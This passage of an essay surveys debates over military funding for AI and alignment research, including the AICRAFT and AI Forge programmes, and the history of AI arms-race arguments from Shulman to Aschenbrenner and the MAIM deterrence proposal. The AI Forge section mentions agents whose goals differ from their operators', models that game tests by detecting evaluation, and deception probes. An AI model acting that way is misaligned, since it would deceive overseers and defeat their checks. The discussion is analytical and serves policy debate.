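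Kuipers also had a more practical reason, based on what he had seen happen to colleagues. A researcher starts on a project that is completely fine. When the grant comes up for renewal, students depend on it for their pay, and the programme officer asks only that the proposal use a military example. At the next renewal, money for pure research is short, but the agency can support the lab if it works on an application the military needs. Later the researcher visits commanders to persuade them that the work will help in the field. After a decade or two, Kuipers said, "you have become a different person" and see your younger self as naive.

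Nobody in this story acts in bad faith, and each step is small. But Kuipers was describing people he knew, and he did not say how many others took a grant, finished the work and went no further, cases that would be easy to overlook.

Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta who built robots controlled by living rat neurons, also refused. He relied on civilian grants and turned down an offer from Sandia, a laboratory that works mainly on nuclear weapons. Potter's father had worked on a radar for mapping Venus that later steered cruise missiles, so Potter knew that the Pentagon could use his published results whoever had paid for them. He still did not want the military to be able to claim credit for something he had accomplished. He would not even tell the reporter how his results might be used in a weapon.

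The physicist Peter Zimmerman, by contrast, told his friends to take money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield project of the 1980s, even though he opposed it. He advised them to do useful physics with the money because it would otherwise be wasted. Zimmerman was concerned with how a grant was spent, while Kuipers also saw it as a public act, and doing good physics with the money would not have changed what that act meant to people watching.

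### Bryson's defence

In *Why I took military funding* (2016), Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who had moved from the United States to England, defended accepting money from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Replying to someone who had lectured her on the subject, she wrote that it is "trivially easy to be a purist".

The Air Force had invited Bryson to improve the use of agent-based models in social science. These models simulate many simple individuals interacting, so that researchers can see what patterns result. She gave two reasons for accepting. First, she wrote that people who think nobody should do such research because the military paid for it should not be using the internet. This argument seemed decisive to her, but it did not overcome her own pacifist instincts. The second reason, which did, was that the call was about cultural variation. Bryson believed that American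 planners had made mistakes between 2001 and 2004 that killed many Afghans and Iraqis, and that they might have avoided some of these mistakes if they had understood how differently people from other cultures would behave. The mistakes were already public knowledge when the Air Force approached her in March 2008.

While Bryson was deciding, a colleague asked how she could do work that might affect where a bomb falls. Bryson answered that she published all her code, did not know who used it, and might already be affecting that. The colleague replied angrily that this was why she herself studied the evolution of language, which nobody could use for good or ill. The core of Bryson's Air Force proposal came from Bryson's own research on the evolution of language, and she called the idea that such research has no uses "the myth of basic research".

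When she was finishing her doctorate in the early 2000s, the only American funding in her area of AI was for battlefield robotics. She did not think reducing human involvement in war made the world safer, and she took a job in England largely to avoid that work.

Bryson decided whether to accept defence money based on the project, and Kuipers based on the funder. Her approach allows more research, including work that helps a military kill fewer people by mistake. It also relies on scientists judging projects soundly even when their labs need funding renewed, which Kuipers doubted they would do. Bryson's history is some evidence against him, since she refused one kind of defence work and later accepted another. But she could leave the country, and a professor with ten students to pay may feel less free to refuse.

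Bryson's point about open code is a good reply to anyone who thinks that refusing a grant keeps research out of weapons, but it leaves out the funder's influence over which questions people study. She conceded this influence, writing that the military-industrial complex exists, that universities are partly in it, and that it helps determine how much money each discipline gets, possibly at the expense of the variety that basic research needs.

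### What the Pentagon asks for

Many researchers treat basic research as morally different from applied work because nobody has yet given it a use. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied how the Pentagon uses the term "basic research" when it asks academics for proposals. They started with 46,175 calls for proposals on the US government's grants website, kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, and then kept only PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

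They used software to help choose what to read closely, by searching the collection, matching calls that the Pentagon reissued each year under nearly the same title, and sorting passages by topic. They followed three recurring basic research programmes over time and examined a selection from 101 DARPA documents that a search for "AI" returned. They did not measure how common any feature was, and described their findings as indicative.

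The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship is one of their clearest examples. It invites "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. It also aims to train students for the defence workforce. An Army call for historically Black colleges seeks basic research on laser sensing and mentions artillery targeting as a possible use. A third call, on networks of battlefield devices, funds a core of basic research and offers a route to applied research funding, much like the second step on Kuipers's slope.

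In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience topic covered soldiers' resilience and devices to help them recover from brain injuries. In later calls, the Pentagon wanted research on how the brain might inspire better AI and on using the same kind of device to connect soldiers to AI systems.

Widder and colleagues conclude that the Pentagon enlists researchers in military aims through the label "basic research". Applicants learn to think about their problems as the Pentagon does to improve their chances of funding, while the label lets them feel unconnected to any weapon. Widder and colleagues call the enlistment mutual, because academics also influence what the Pentagon wants. Techniques appeared in its grant calls shortly after they became popular in universities. As late as 2018, the Pentagon described deep learning, which relies on large neural networks, as having "crippling fragility" in one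 call, and it excluded the technique from some others. It embraced deep learning in its calls after about 2020, well after academics and companies had, so in this case it seems to have followed researchers more than it led them.

A call for proposals records what an agency hopes to buy, but not who won the money, what they did with it or whether any soldier ever used the result. Widder and colleagues say that a study of the contracts awarded would deepen their work. A call also doesn't show what applicants were thinking. A mathematician may add a paragraph about battlefields to her proposal and then do the research she had already planned. Finding out whether the money changed her research would require comparing her with similar mathematicians on civilian grants, or at least asking her. Gururaja would have been a possible subject, since military funding partly supported his other work.

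Historians have better evidence about the results of military funding. In *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, Joy Rohde (2026) describes Project Michigan, a large Cold War contract for battlefield surveillance at the University of Michigan. The university set aside $250,000 of the contract for basic research by its teaching staff. Psychologists recast their laboratory studies of stress and group problem-solving as research on surveillance systems, and philosophers adapted their theories of logic, a practice defence officials called "painting projects blue".

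The effects of defence funding can be superficial, but in physics they went deeper. By 1949 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied 96% of federal money for the physical sciences on American campuses. By the mid-1960s three quarters of new physics PhDs specialised in nuclear or solid-state physics, the areas that security agencies funded best, and some physicists dismissed cosmology as not real physics. Rohde chose this history to argue against a computing centre that Michigan planned to share with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, but the physics figures are still hard to explain without the agencies' money. Physicists then had almost nowhere else to apply for funding, which is not true of AI researchers today.

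### AICRAFT

By 2026 many people in AI safety worked on alignment full time, usually funded by philanthropists or AI companies. That spring, a project called AICRAFT offered some of them DARPA-funded help. AE Studio, a software company with its own alignment researchers, ran the project and advertised it on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place.

AICRAFT paid mostly for engineers. AE Studio believed that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, and that the United States has far more machine learning engineers than alignment experts. It planned to choose six researchers and give each a managed engineering team for two weeks. Each researcher would spend about two hours a week explaining the idea and reviewing progress, and would receive $1,000. The team would do at least 60 hours of work, and the program would provide cloud computing and access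 to leading models. The researcher would get a final report, and the most promising pilot might continue for three months. Applicants needed an idea in alignment, control or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) that two weeks of work could support or refute. AE Studio particularly wanted risky ideas that no employer or funder would back.

These sums are small, with the six stipends totalling $6,000, but AE Studio hoped that good results would persuade the government to fund alignment research on a scale private donors could not match. It argued that the armed forces need this research more than most customers, because they cannot field a system that pursues hidden goals or behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions.

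One reader, strongly opposed to war, objected to the advertisement being on the forum at all. This reader thought armed forces were the worst possible partners because they deliberately build dangerous AI, and compared AICRAFT to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. The reader argued that an AI aligned with a military would do what the military wanted, and wanted AI to have firm moral principles of its own, such as a commitment to peace and the law. The reader also said that American actions in Iran and Venezuela made the timing worse.

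A defender of the project replied that AICRAFT was basic research (category 6.1), comparable to work funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), and not the applied work that DARPA also funds. The defender added that even someone who shared the objector's values need not conclude that the work should stop, unless they wanted all basic alignment research to stop.

The defender was right about the budget category, and it does matter, because a two-week test of an interpretability method is a long way from a weapon. But the objection was to the funder and to what alignment would mean in its hands, and the category doesn't resolve either concern. The comparison with the NSF is also hasty. If the calls that Widder and colleagues read are typical, the Pentagon often chooses basic research with military needs in mind, and AE Studio had itself presented military requirements as a reason for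 DARPA to pay. A person can also support basic research on alignment without wanting DARPA to fund it.

Another commenter made a stronger case for the project, arguing that if alignment researchers refused the Pentagon's money, the Pentagon would build AI anyway with whoever was left, and its systems would be less safe. By refusing, the researchers would avoid complicity but bring about what they feared. Nobody had turned the wish to give AI a love of peace into a method.

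This argument assumes that the research won't happen if researchers refuse the money. But someone who declines DARPA's offer and runs the same experiment on a charity's grant withholds nothing from the Pentagon, which can read the paper. The argument is strongest for ideas that have no other funder, which are the ones AE Studio asked for. It is weaker on peaceful values. In 2002 Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that would refuse to fight for the wrong side. Such an AI is technically hard to build, but that does not show that one that obeys a general is an adequate substitute.

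Other readers asked who would judge the proposals, and what the officials deciding on any expansion believed about alignment. AE Studio answered that it was choosing the pilots itself and wanted a wide range of ideas, but any extension would depend on DARPA. One reader also asked who would own the code and data, and what a researcher would have to do to publish. These terms may matter more than the budget category, because the field depends on sharing results.

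### AI Forge and verified software

In June 2026 the government offered much more money through AI Forge. DARPA and the NSF run the programme jointly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian government body that tests AI models. DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge, invited universities to propose projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. A supporter shared the invitation with alignment researchers in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, hoping it would help alignment research reach military systems.

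DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out a research agenda of 15 challenges, five each on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. Much of the agenda would be familiar to safety researchers at frontier labs. One challenge is to build secure sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do, on the assumption that the agent's goals may differ from its operator's. Another is to design tests that a model cannot game by detecting that it is being tested, including probes for deception. DARPA also wants models that detect when a task is beyond their abilities, then stop and request human input.

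DARPA argues that industry neglects these problems because solving them brings no quick profit. This argument is more convincing for some challenges than others. A company has little commercial reason to study how an agent might leak secrets between classification levels, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have interpretability teams.

The agenda also contains unusually direct evidence that funders steer research. DARPA expects the programme to help steer the broader AI community towards capabilities that national security needs. One challenge concerns continual learning, in which a deployed system keeps learning from new data, which could let an enemy corrupt it gradually. Some safety researchers would question whether a weapon or a command system should learn in the field at all, but DARPA has already concluded that the "operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks",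 and asks universities to make it secure. Another challenge is to find ways of correcting an agent in action "without degrading mission performance", whereas a researcher with no military sponsor might accept a failed mission if that made the off switch reliable.

At a workshop in January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the challenges. Influence therefore ran in both directions, as Widder and colleagues would have predicted, though the universities that will do the research joined later. DARPA plans to revise the agenda every six months. It is too early to judge the results, because in August GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the site that hosts the programme's forum, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

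DARPA's interest in trustworthy AI is older than AI Forge. The calls that Widder and colleagues read include one from 2021 for machines that can adjust to events their designers did not foresee, with drone swarms among the intended uses. Another, from 2022, sought AI that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and gives stronger assurances about its behaviour. Officials wrote in the 2022 call that trust was key to the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous systems.

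A newer programme, CLARA, offers up to $2 million over 24 months for AI that mathematicians can verify, according to the grants-listing site Granted AI. Recipients are to combine neural networks with logic programs and Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on one another. Possible uses range from medicine to command and control. All the software must be open source.

### Who else would pay?

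Some organisations already take money from both defence agencies and the AI safety community. The Topos Institute is a nonprofit that applies category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine, to science and technology, including the design of safer AI. Its *Supporters* page lists DARPA and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research among its grant-makers, along with the NSF and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much of the AI safety field, is a major donor. The institute gives no sums, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its work the defence grants fund.

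Category theorists had argued over defence money well before AICRAFT. In an online discussion, Master and Baez (2021) named two colleagues who took it, one of whom, David Spivak, co-founded Topos. John Baez pointed out that the military had long supported category theory. Jade Master was interested in the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck's stricter position, which was to object even to working with people who worked with the military. By that standard, a safety researcher funded only by charity could not collaborate with Topos. Kuipers's rule is much easier to follow because it covers only the money a researcher accepts.

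Alignment researchers have civilian alternatives. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI safe (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). The institute says it backed 60 projects in the first round. It is less certain that American researchers can rely on civilian funding. Rohde notes that deep cuts to the NSF and the National Institutes of Health have increased the pressure on academics to fit their questions to whatever money remains. Even the NSF's contribution to AI Forge serves a national security agenda.

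Defence money is also unreliable. In 2025 the Defense Department sent Cornell University more than 75 stop-work orders (Timperlake, 2025, *The Defense Department Should Restore Cornell University's Research Funding*). A safety group that had hired staff on such grants could lose the grants for reasons unrelated to its research. That risk might also make the group slower to criticise the Pentagon, though none of the cases here shows that happening.

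### Secrecy, dual use and legitimacy

Of the objections to military funding, secrecy applies least to basic research grants. CLARA's open-source rule would satisfy most academics, and Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, requires by default that researchers be free to publish. But the university allows exceptions, and the risk of secrecy grows as research gets closer to an application. If a safety researcher finds a way to make a military AI agent ignore its operators, the Pentagon will have a good reason to classify the finding, and a developer whose civilian model has the same flaw may never hear of it.

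Dual use is harder to avoid. A method that keeps an AI agent within its orders could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also make a general confident enough to send out armed drones without supervision. The 2022 call explicitly makes this connection between trust and autonomy. DARPA offers a similar hypothesis on its *AI Forge* page, that research on interpretability, control and robustness can speed up the adoption of AI by companies and federal agencies. Since the Pentagon can use published alignment research whoever pays for it, refusing a grant does little to prevent this. The choice of topic has more effect, because work on detecting deception helps almost everyone who uses AI, while work on keeping a swarm fighting after the enemy has captured part of it mainly helps those who operate swarms.

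Kuipers's argument still applies most strongly to legitimacy. When respected alignment researchers put their names to a DARPA project, they make it easier for students to see military AI as a normal part of safety work. AICRAFT's supporters wanted a similar effect in the other direction, with the rest of the government taking alignment seriously because DARPA was involved. A researcher could reasonably accept the first effect to get the second, particularly if government money on that scale would otherwise go entirely to making AI more powerful. But this would not be worthwhile if the project led to nothing beyond $1,000 and two weeks of engineering.

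Universities have sometimes set rules so that individual researchers don't have to settle these questions alone. In 1968, after years of argument over classified work for the Vietnam War, the University of Michigan barred contracts whose specific purpose was "to destroy human life or incapacitate human beings". It also refused contracts that let an outsider veto publication, unless the research would contribute significantly to knowledge. AICRAFT would easily pass the first test, but whether it would pass the second depends on the publication terms that the LessWrong reader had asked about.

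## The arms race argument, 2009 to 2025

One defender of AICRAFT argued that the Pentagon would build AI whether or not careful researchers helped. The arms race argument applies the same reasoning to foreign governments. It is the claim that rivals' work on AI changes what a cautious developer or state should do. People on the transhumanist lists had used it to argue against regulating civilian research. From 2009, researchers at the Singularity Institute and in Oxford used it to argue for cooperation between rivals. By 2024, a former OpenAI researcher was using it to argue that the US government should build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before China did.

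### Arms control and the West Point cadets

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute returned to the old dispute over whether competition between countries would defeat any attempt to regulate AI. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that might follow once AI systems can design better AI systems. Opponents of regulation sometimes cited the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Shulman examined where that comparison fails.

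Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison in the outline of a later paper. They thought drones and other automated weapons would do little to upset the balance between leading militaries, because a country slightly behind could still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. An intelligence explosion would be different, because it would speed up the development of every kind of weapon. A state with sole access to advanced AI for a few months could set one off, and rivals who were only months behind might find their technology many generations out of date. The leader might then be able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely.

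The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so delays of years between rivals are normal, even when spies help the follower, as they helped the Soviet Union. States that did not trust a rival with so much power, or wanted it for themselves, would have strong reasons to push ahead with AI research and bring it under government control.

The risk of accidents was a reason for restraint. An AI disaster would harm everyone, while most of the benefit of being first would go to the winner, so each state would be tempted to take more risk than was good for the world. For example, more computing power would let AI systems run faster or in more copies, which would speed up research but make it impossible for people to supervise them closely. Shulman and Armstrong expected the states that were most optimistic or careless about these risks to take the lead.

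Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to reach one. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and large specialised plants, whereas AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so verifying compliance would require very intrusive monitoring of both across whole countries. Other states can punish a country that cheats on a nuclear treaty, but a country that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be too strong to punish. They did think that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could then enforce safety rules on everyone and proceed slowly. The paper was mostly about the dangers of racing, but this possibility already gave a cautious state a reason to want to win.

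In a footnote to *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers described a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. They considered whether the military or another part of the government might try to prevent AI at or above human level because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, since this would only make it more likely that a foreign power would build such AI first. As Chalmers put it, AI smarter than people would be risky from the US government's standpoint, but Chinese AI of this kind, for example, would be far riskier.

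This was one conversation, with no count of how many agreed, and cadets do not make policy. But the officers Goertzel met in 2009 had worried about the same thing, and Smigrodzki had made a similar argument on SL4. The reasoning is sound if the main danger is what the owners of an advanced AI will do with it. If the main danger is that nobody can control it, an American accident would be as bad as a Chinese one, and hurrying would make an accident more likely.

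### Leaks as a check on secret projects

The LessWrong post *Snowdenizing UFAI* (unfriendly AI) quoted Chalmers's footnote and drew a conclusion hostile to the military. It described the American defence and intelligence agencies as a top candidate to build AGI, since they had the money, could hire very good researchers, and had already run the secret Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. If the agencies would not restrain themselves, the post suggested, their staff might. Its title refers to Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor who leaked documents about mass surveillance in 2013 because he thought the surveillance was wrong. The post proposed that AI researchers pledge to fight unsafe AGI projects by complaining internally, working through outside allies or "even by revealing the risks to the public".

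The writer was more interested in the fear of leaks than in the leaks themselves. After Snowden's leaks, intelligence agencies let staff open sensitive files only in pairs, and they were probably turning away good applicants. A secret AI project would move more slowly if its managers distrusted their best people.

One commenter replied that some researchers would always refuse the pledge and that the government would prefer to hire them, leaving its project with fewer people who cared about safety than if nobody had ever proposed a pledge. The writer answered that only a handful of people might be capable of building AGI, so a norm among them could be enough. Others were not persuaded. One could think of only ten or twenty leaks on ethical grounds in two decades, although about five million Americans reportedly held high security clearances. Another expected that a leak would make the government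 hurry, because it would have lost some of its lead. A third repeated the West Point argument that a country whose researchers had fewer scruples would pull ahead.

The first objection, which came up again in the argument over AICRAFT, is the hardest to answer. It is weaker against Kuipers, who did not claim that refusing defence grants would slow anyone down.

The commenters also argued about how much risk a government would accept. One guessed that the Manhattan Project would have gone ahead unless the chance of igniting the atmosphere had reached some threshold between 1% and 10%. Another answered that ten AI projects, each with a 9% risk, would give a 90% chance of extinction, though the figure is about 61% if the risks are independent. A third commenter objected that only the first AI would matter, because it would leave no chance for a second.

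### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model based on the same assumption that only the first AI matters. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Nick Bostrom directed, published the paper. The teams in the model could be companies or countries. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

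A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is therefore worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to the rival, which would win the race but might cause a disaster. If the rival stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the rival values that success at 1 − *e*, so staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival has no reason to overtake as long as

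*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. The rival could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it has no reason to, because winning that way would be worth just under 0.3 and staying behind is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Once enmity falls to 0.3 or below, the leader can take every precaution.

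The leader could also get from 70% to 40% by doubling its lead to 0.6 while enmity stays at 1. Armstrong and colleagues recommended lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology and merging projects, but a reader who expects enmity between great powers to last can use the same formula to argue for getting further ahead. The model can't be used to determine which policy is better, because it takes each team's capability as given. In practice, a country that tries to extend its lead may alarm its rival into spending more, which would shrink the lead and raise enmity.

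The paper's most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams with enmity of 1 draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 2. The paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both. With five teams and full information, the risk rises to 67%. A team that knows nothing gains too little from a small cut in safety to justify the danger, while a team that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety. Ignorance is always safest in the model, but when enmity is low and capability matters little, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

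Armstrong and colleagues listed several simplifications in their model: every team feels the same enmity towards every other, teams know capabilities exactly or not at all, and they go straight to the final outcome instead of reacting to each other over time. The paper also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. Teams cannot spy, sabotage each other or drop out. More safety always slows a team down, although making a system reliable might let an army use it sooner. Nobody has measured enmity between the United States and China on this scale, so the 70% figure illustrates the incentives and is not a forecast.

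If information can make a race worse, publishing papers about races might too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) described a worry, raised by a friend of the writer, that governments would start racing earlier if the idea became well known. The essay discussed whether to promote cooperation without explaining why, but favoured open discussion because films had already made powerful AI familiar and governments that thought about the problem decades ahead would have time to negotiate. It also argued that a race between governments might be easier to manage than one among a dozen private developers.

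The friend had a point, since the argument did reach governments, and some of the people who brought it to them wanted the United States to race. It is hard to say how much the safety researchers contributed, because ChatGPT and China's progress would have drawn officials' attention anyway.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) made the best-known case for racing. Aschenbrenner published the 165-page series of essays himself that June. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, and was already familiar in AI safety circles, according to Fortune (2025).

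Aschenbrenner roughly compared OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschooler and its GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and he thought continued progress made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected AI systems to then take over AI research and superintelligence to follow soon after, giving the country that had it a decisive economic and military advantage. He believed that China was still in the running and that American companies protected their work so badly that they were handing over the key secrets "on a silver platter" (Aschenbrenner, 2024). In a passage that Axios quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicted that crucial breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

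Aschenbrenner concluded that no start-up could handle superintelligence. He argued that a company could not defend itself against a foreign intelligence service and should not be in charge of the most important weapon in the world. He expected the US government to draw the leading labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner called controlling much smarter AI an unsolved but solvable problem, and warned that failure during a rapid intelligence explosion could easily be catastrophic. He thought a two-year lead would leave time to deal with this, but a two-month lead might not. Shulman and Armstrong had started from almost the same premises, including the winner-take-all race and the risk of accidents, but they saw a state's "AI Manhattan Project" as part of the danger, while he saw it as the way to get through it. In the terms of the 2013 model, he wanted to increase *d* because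 he did not expect *e* to fall.

Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, noted that Aschenbrenner said he believed in the private sector and would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement" in industry, but three pages later called for what Dubach describes as the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. The two views are compatible if superintelligence is an exception. Aschenbrenner's reassurance that American checks and balances have lasted for over 200 years is less convincing, because those institutions have never had to restrain a government with a weapon that made it stronger than every other state and its own citizens combined. Shulman and Armstrong had named permanent totalitarianism as one possible result of a national monopoly.

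The idea of a government project soon gained official support when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its 2024 annual report for a programme to reach AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" did much to make the idea mainstream. It also says China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related argument in 2024 for a coalition of democracies with "robust military superiority".

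Some critics attacked the forecast, including Kannegieter (2024), who argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the 2027 date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The date matters because a country that has twenty years can try diplomacy first. AI has improved so quickly since 2024 that the date is now harder to dismiss, but a correct date would not prove the rest of the argument.

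*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* examines the claim that AI could give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom, who coined the term in 2014, meant an advantage big enough for "complete world domination". Amodei's "robust military superiority" sounds much weaker. The difference affects how much danger a race could justify, because a government might accept a serious risk to avoid domination by a rival, but hardly the same risk for a smaller military advantage.

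*Against Aschenbrenner* raises a different objection, based on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of national security when influential people persuade others to treat it as one. It draws on Sears (2023), who argued that great powers fail to deal with threats to humanity because they put national security first. On this view, Aschenbrenner was encouraging the same focus on national security that makes such threats hard to deal with. The essay also argues that he did not properly consider a pause and was too pessimistic about working with other countries.

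This shows that acting on Aschenbrenner's claim about China can help make it true, because China has a much better reason to start a Manhattan Project for superintelligence if the United States announces one. He may still have been right, since a claim can be both dangerous and true.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, went further and argued that China would attack such a project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied data to AI companies and worked for the Pentagon. They rejected Aschenbrenner's plan because they agreed with him that superintelligence could let one state dominate the others.

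They imagined the project as a compound in the American desert, full of AI chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites would easily find it. If the Americans lost control of their AI, China would be in danger, and if they kept control, China would be at the Americans' mercy. In either case, Chinese leaders would have reason to stop the project and would not wait for it to finish.

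Hendrycks and colleagues called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that bids for AI dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could start by spying on it, then use planted or coerced insiders to tamper with the model or its training data while hackers quietly degraded the training. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues believed this was already the situation between the great powers, because data centres are so hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

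They wanted states to keep the standoff stable by making clear which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and accepting inspections. They also advised against fortifying data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 for a similar reason: a country that feels safe from retaliation may be tempted to strike first.

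The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argued that a voluntary moratorium was unlikely to work. Its supporters want to pause AI development once models can hack or operate on their own, but militaries want those capabilities. Without inspections or a threat of force, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Hendrycks and colleagues were at least as worried about losing control as Aschenbrenner was. They considered loss of control "highly likely" if people let AI systems run AI research at full speed with the safeguards of the time. They feared that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more to avoid falling behind, in the spirit of the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". The 2013 model left out this attitude, which corresponds to an enmity above 1. Hendrycks and colleagues contrasted it with the caution of Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who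 set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. But the project's scientists calculated that the risk was below that limit, so, as Shulman and Armstrong had already observed, the episode is little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a catastrophe.

The strategy supports defence work. It recommends AI-enabled weapons, the careful use of AI in command systems, and domestic production of chips and drones. It also warns that armed forces could gradually become so dependent on AI that people no longer meaningfully control those forces, through steps that each seem sensible at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues class human control of AI-assisted command as a "wicked problem", one with no final solution, so they were recommending a use of AI that they did not know how to make safe. Their plan also relies on soldiers and spies to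 stop a dangerous AI project, the kind of project that *Snowdenizing UFAI* had expected them to run.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that people were not doing well even on the problems the strategy treats as merely technical, since nobody had a useful AI system that users could not trick into answering harmful requests. He also doubted that preparing cyberattacks on data centres was obviously a good idea.

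*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence, which it considers a promising alternative to racing because two countries that threaten each other's AI projects both slow down. But it expects deterrence only to delay AI, and it warns of military escalation. If AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, countries could only threaten each other with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

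Secrecy is another problem. Hendrycks and colleagues saw an advantage in cyberattacks because the results of a training run are hard to predict even without bugs, so the victim may not notice the interference. But an unnoticed attack can only delay a project, not serve as a warning to stop. They do say that each side must know the other is ready to attack, but governments would then have to advertise a capability whose best tools work only while they stay hidden.

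Deterrence also requires states to know a lot about each other's projects, and in the 2013 model that knowledge increased the danger. Both claims can be true, because a team in the model could respond to a close rival only by cutting its own precautions, while under MAIM a state can disable the rival's project instead. But a spy who learns that a foreign project is dangerous will also learn how close it is to success, and a government that doubts it can sabotage that project may speed up its own.

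### Whether rivals can make a deal

In 2010 Chalmers mentioned China only as an example of a foreign power, and the teams in the 2013 model had no nationality. The Center on Long-Term Risk expected governments to end up in control, by taking over companies' projects if necessary. In 2024 private companies were leading AI development, and Aschenbrenner was writing specifically about China as the rival. Naming an authoritarian state with a record of spying as the competitor makes it easier to believe that the only safe outcome is to beat it, rather than to see the race as a problem both sides might want to solve.

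The expected arrival of AGI also moved closer. Shulman's paper dealt with AI that might arrive at some point in the 21st century, when the Center on Long-Term Risk could still reasonably say that a country would lose little by waiting. If AGI is three years away, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate will come too late. But three years is also very little time to learn how to control AI, so a near date strengthens the case for stopping as much as the case for speed. Military writers noticed the change. According to *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, a few years earlier strategists could laugh at people who warned about AGI.

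A treaty would now be easier to verify in one respect. Shulman and Armstrong feared that a state could build advanced AI with little more than researchers and computers, which are easy to hide. Training a leading model now takes a huge data centre, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that satellites can spot undeclared ones. They also propose tracking chips as governments track enriched uranium. Both methods would stop working if researchers learned to train dangerous models on much less hardware.

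*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), proposes an international body to monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict some research. The proposal resembles Hibbard's from 2003. The speaker admits that it is still difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

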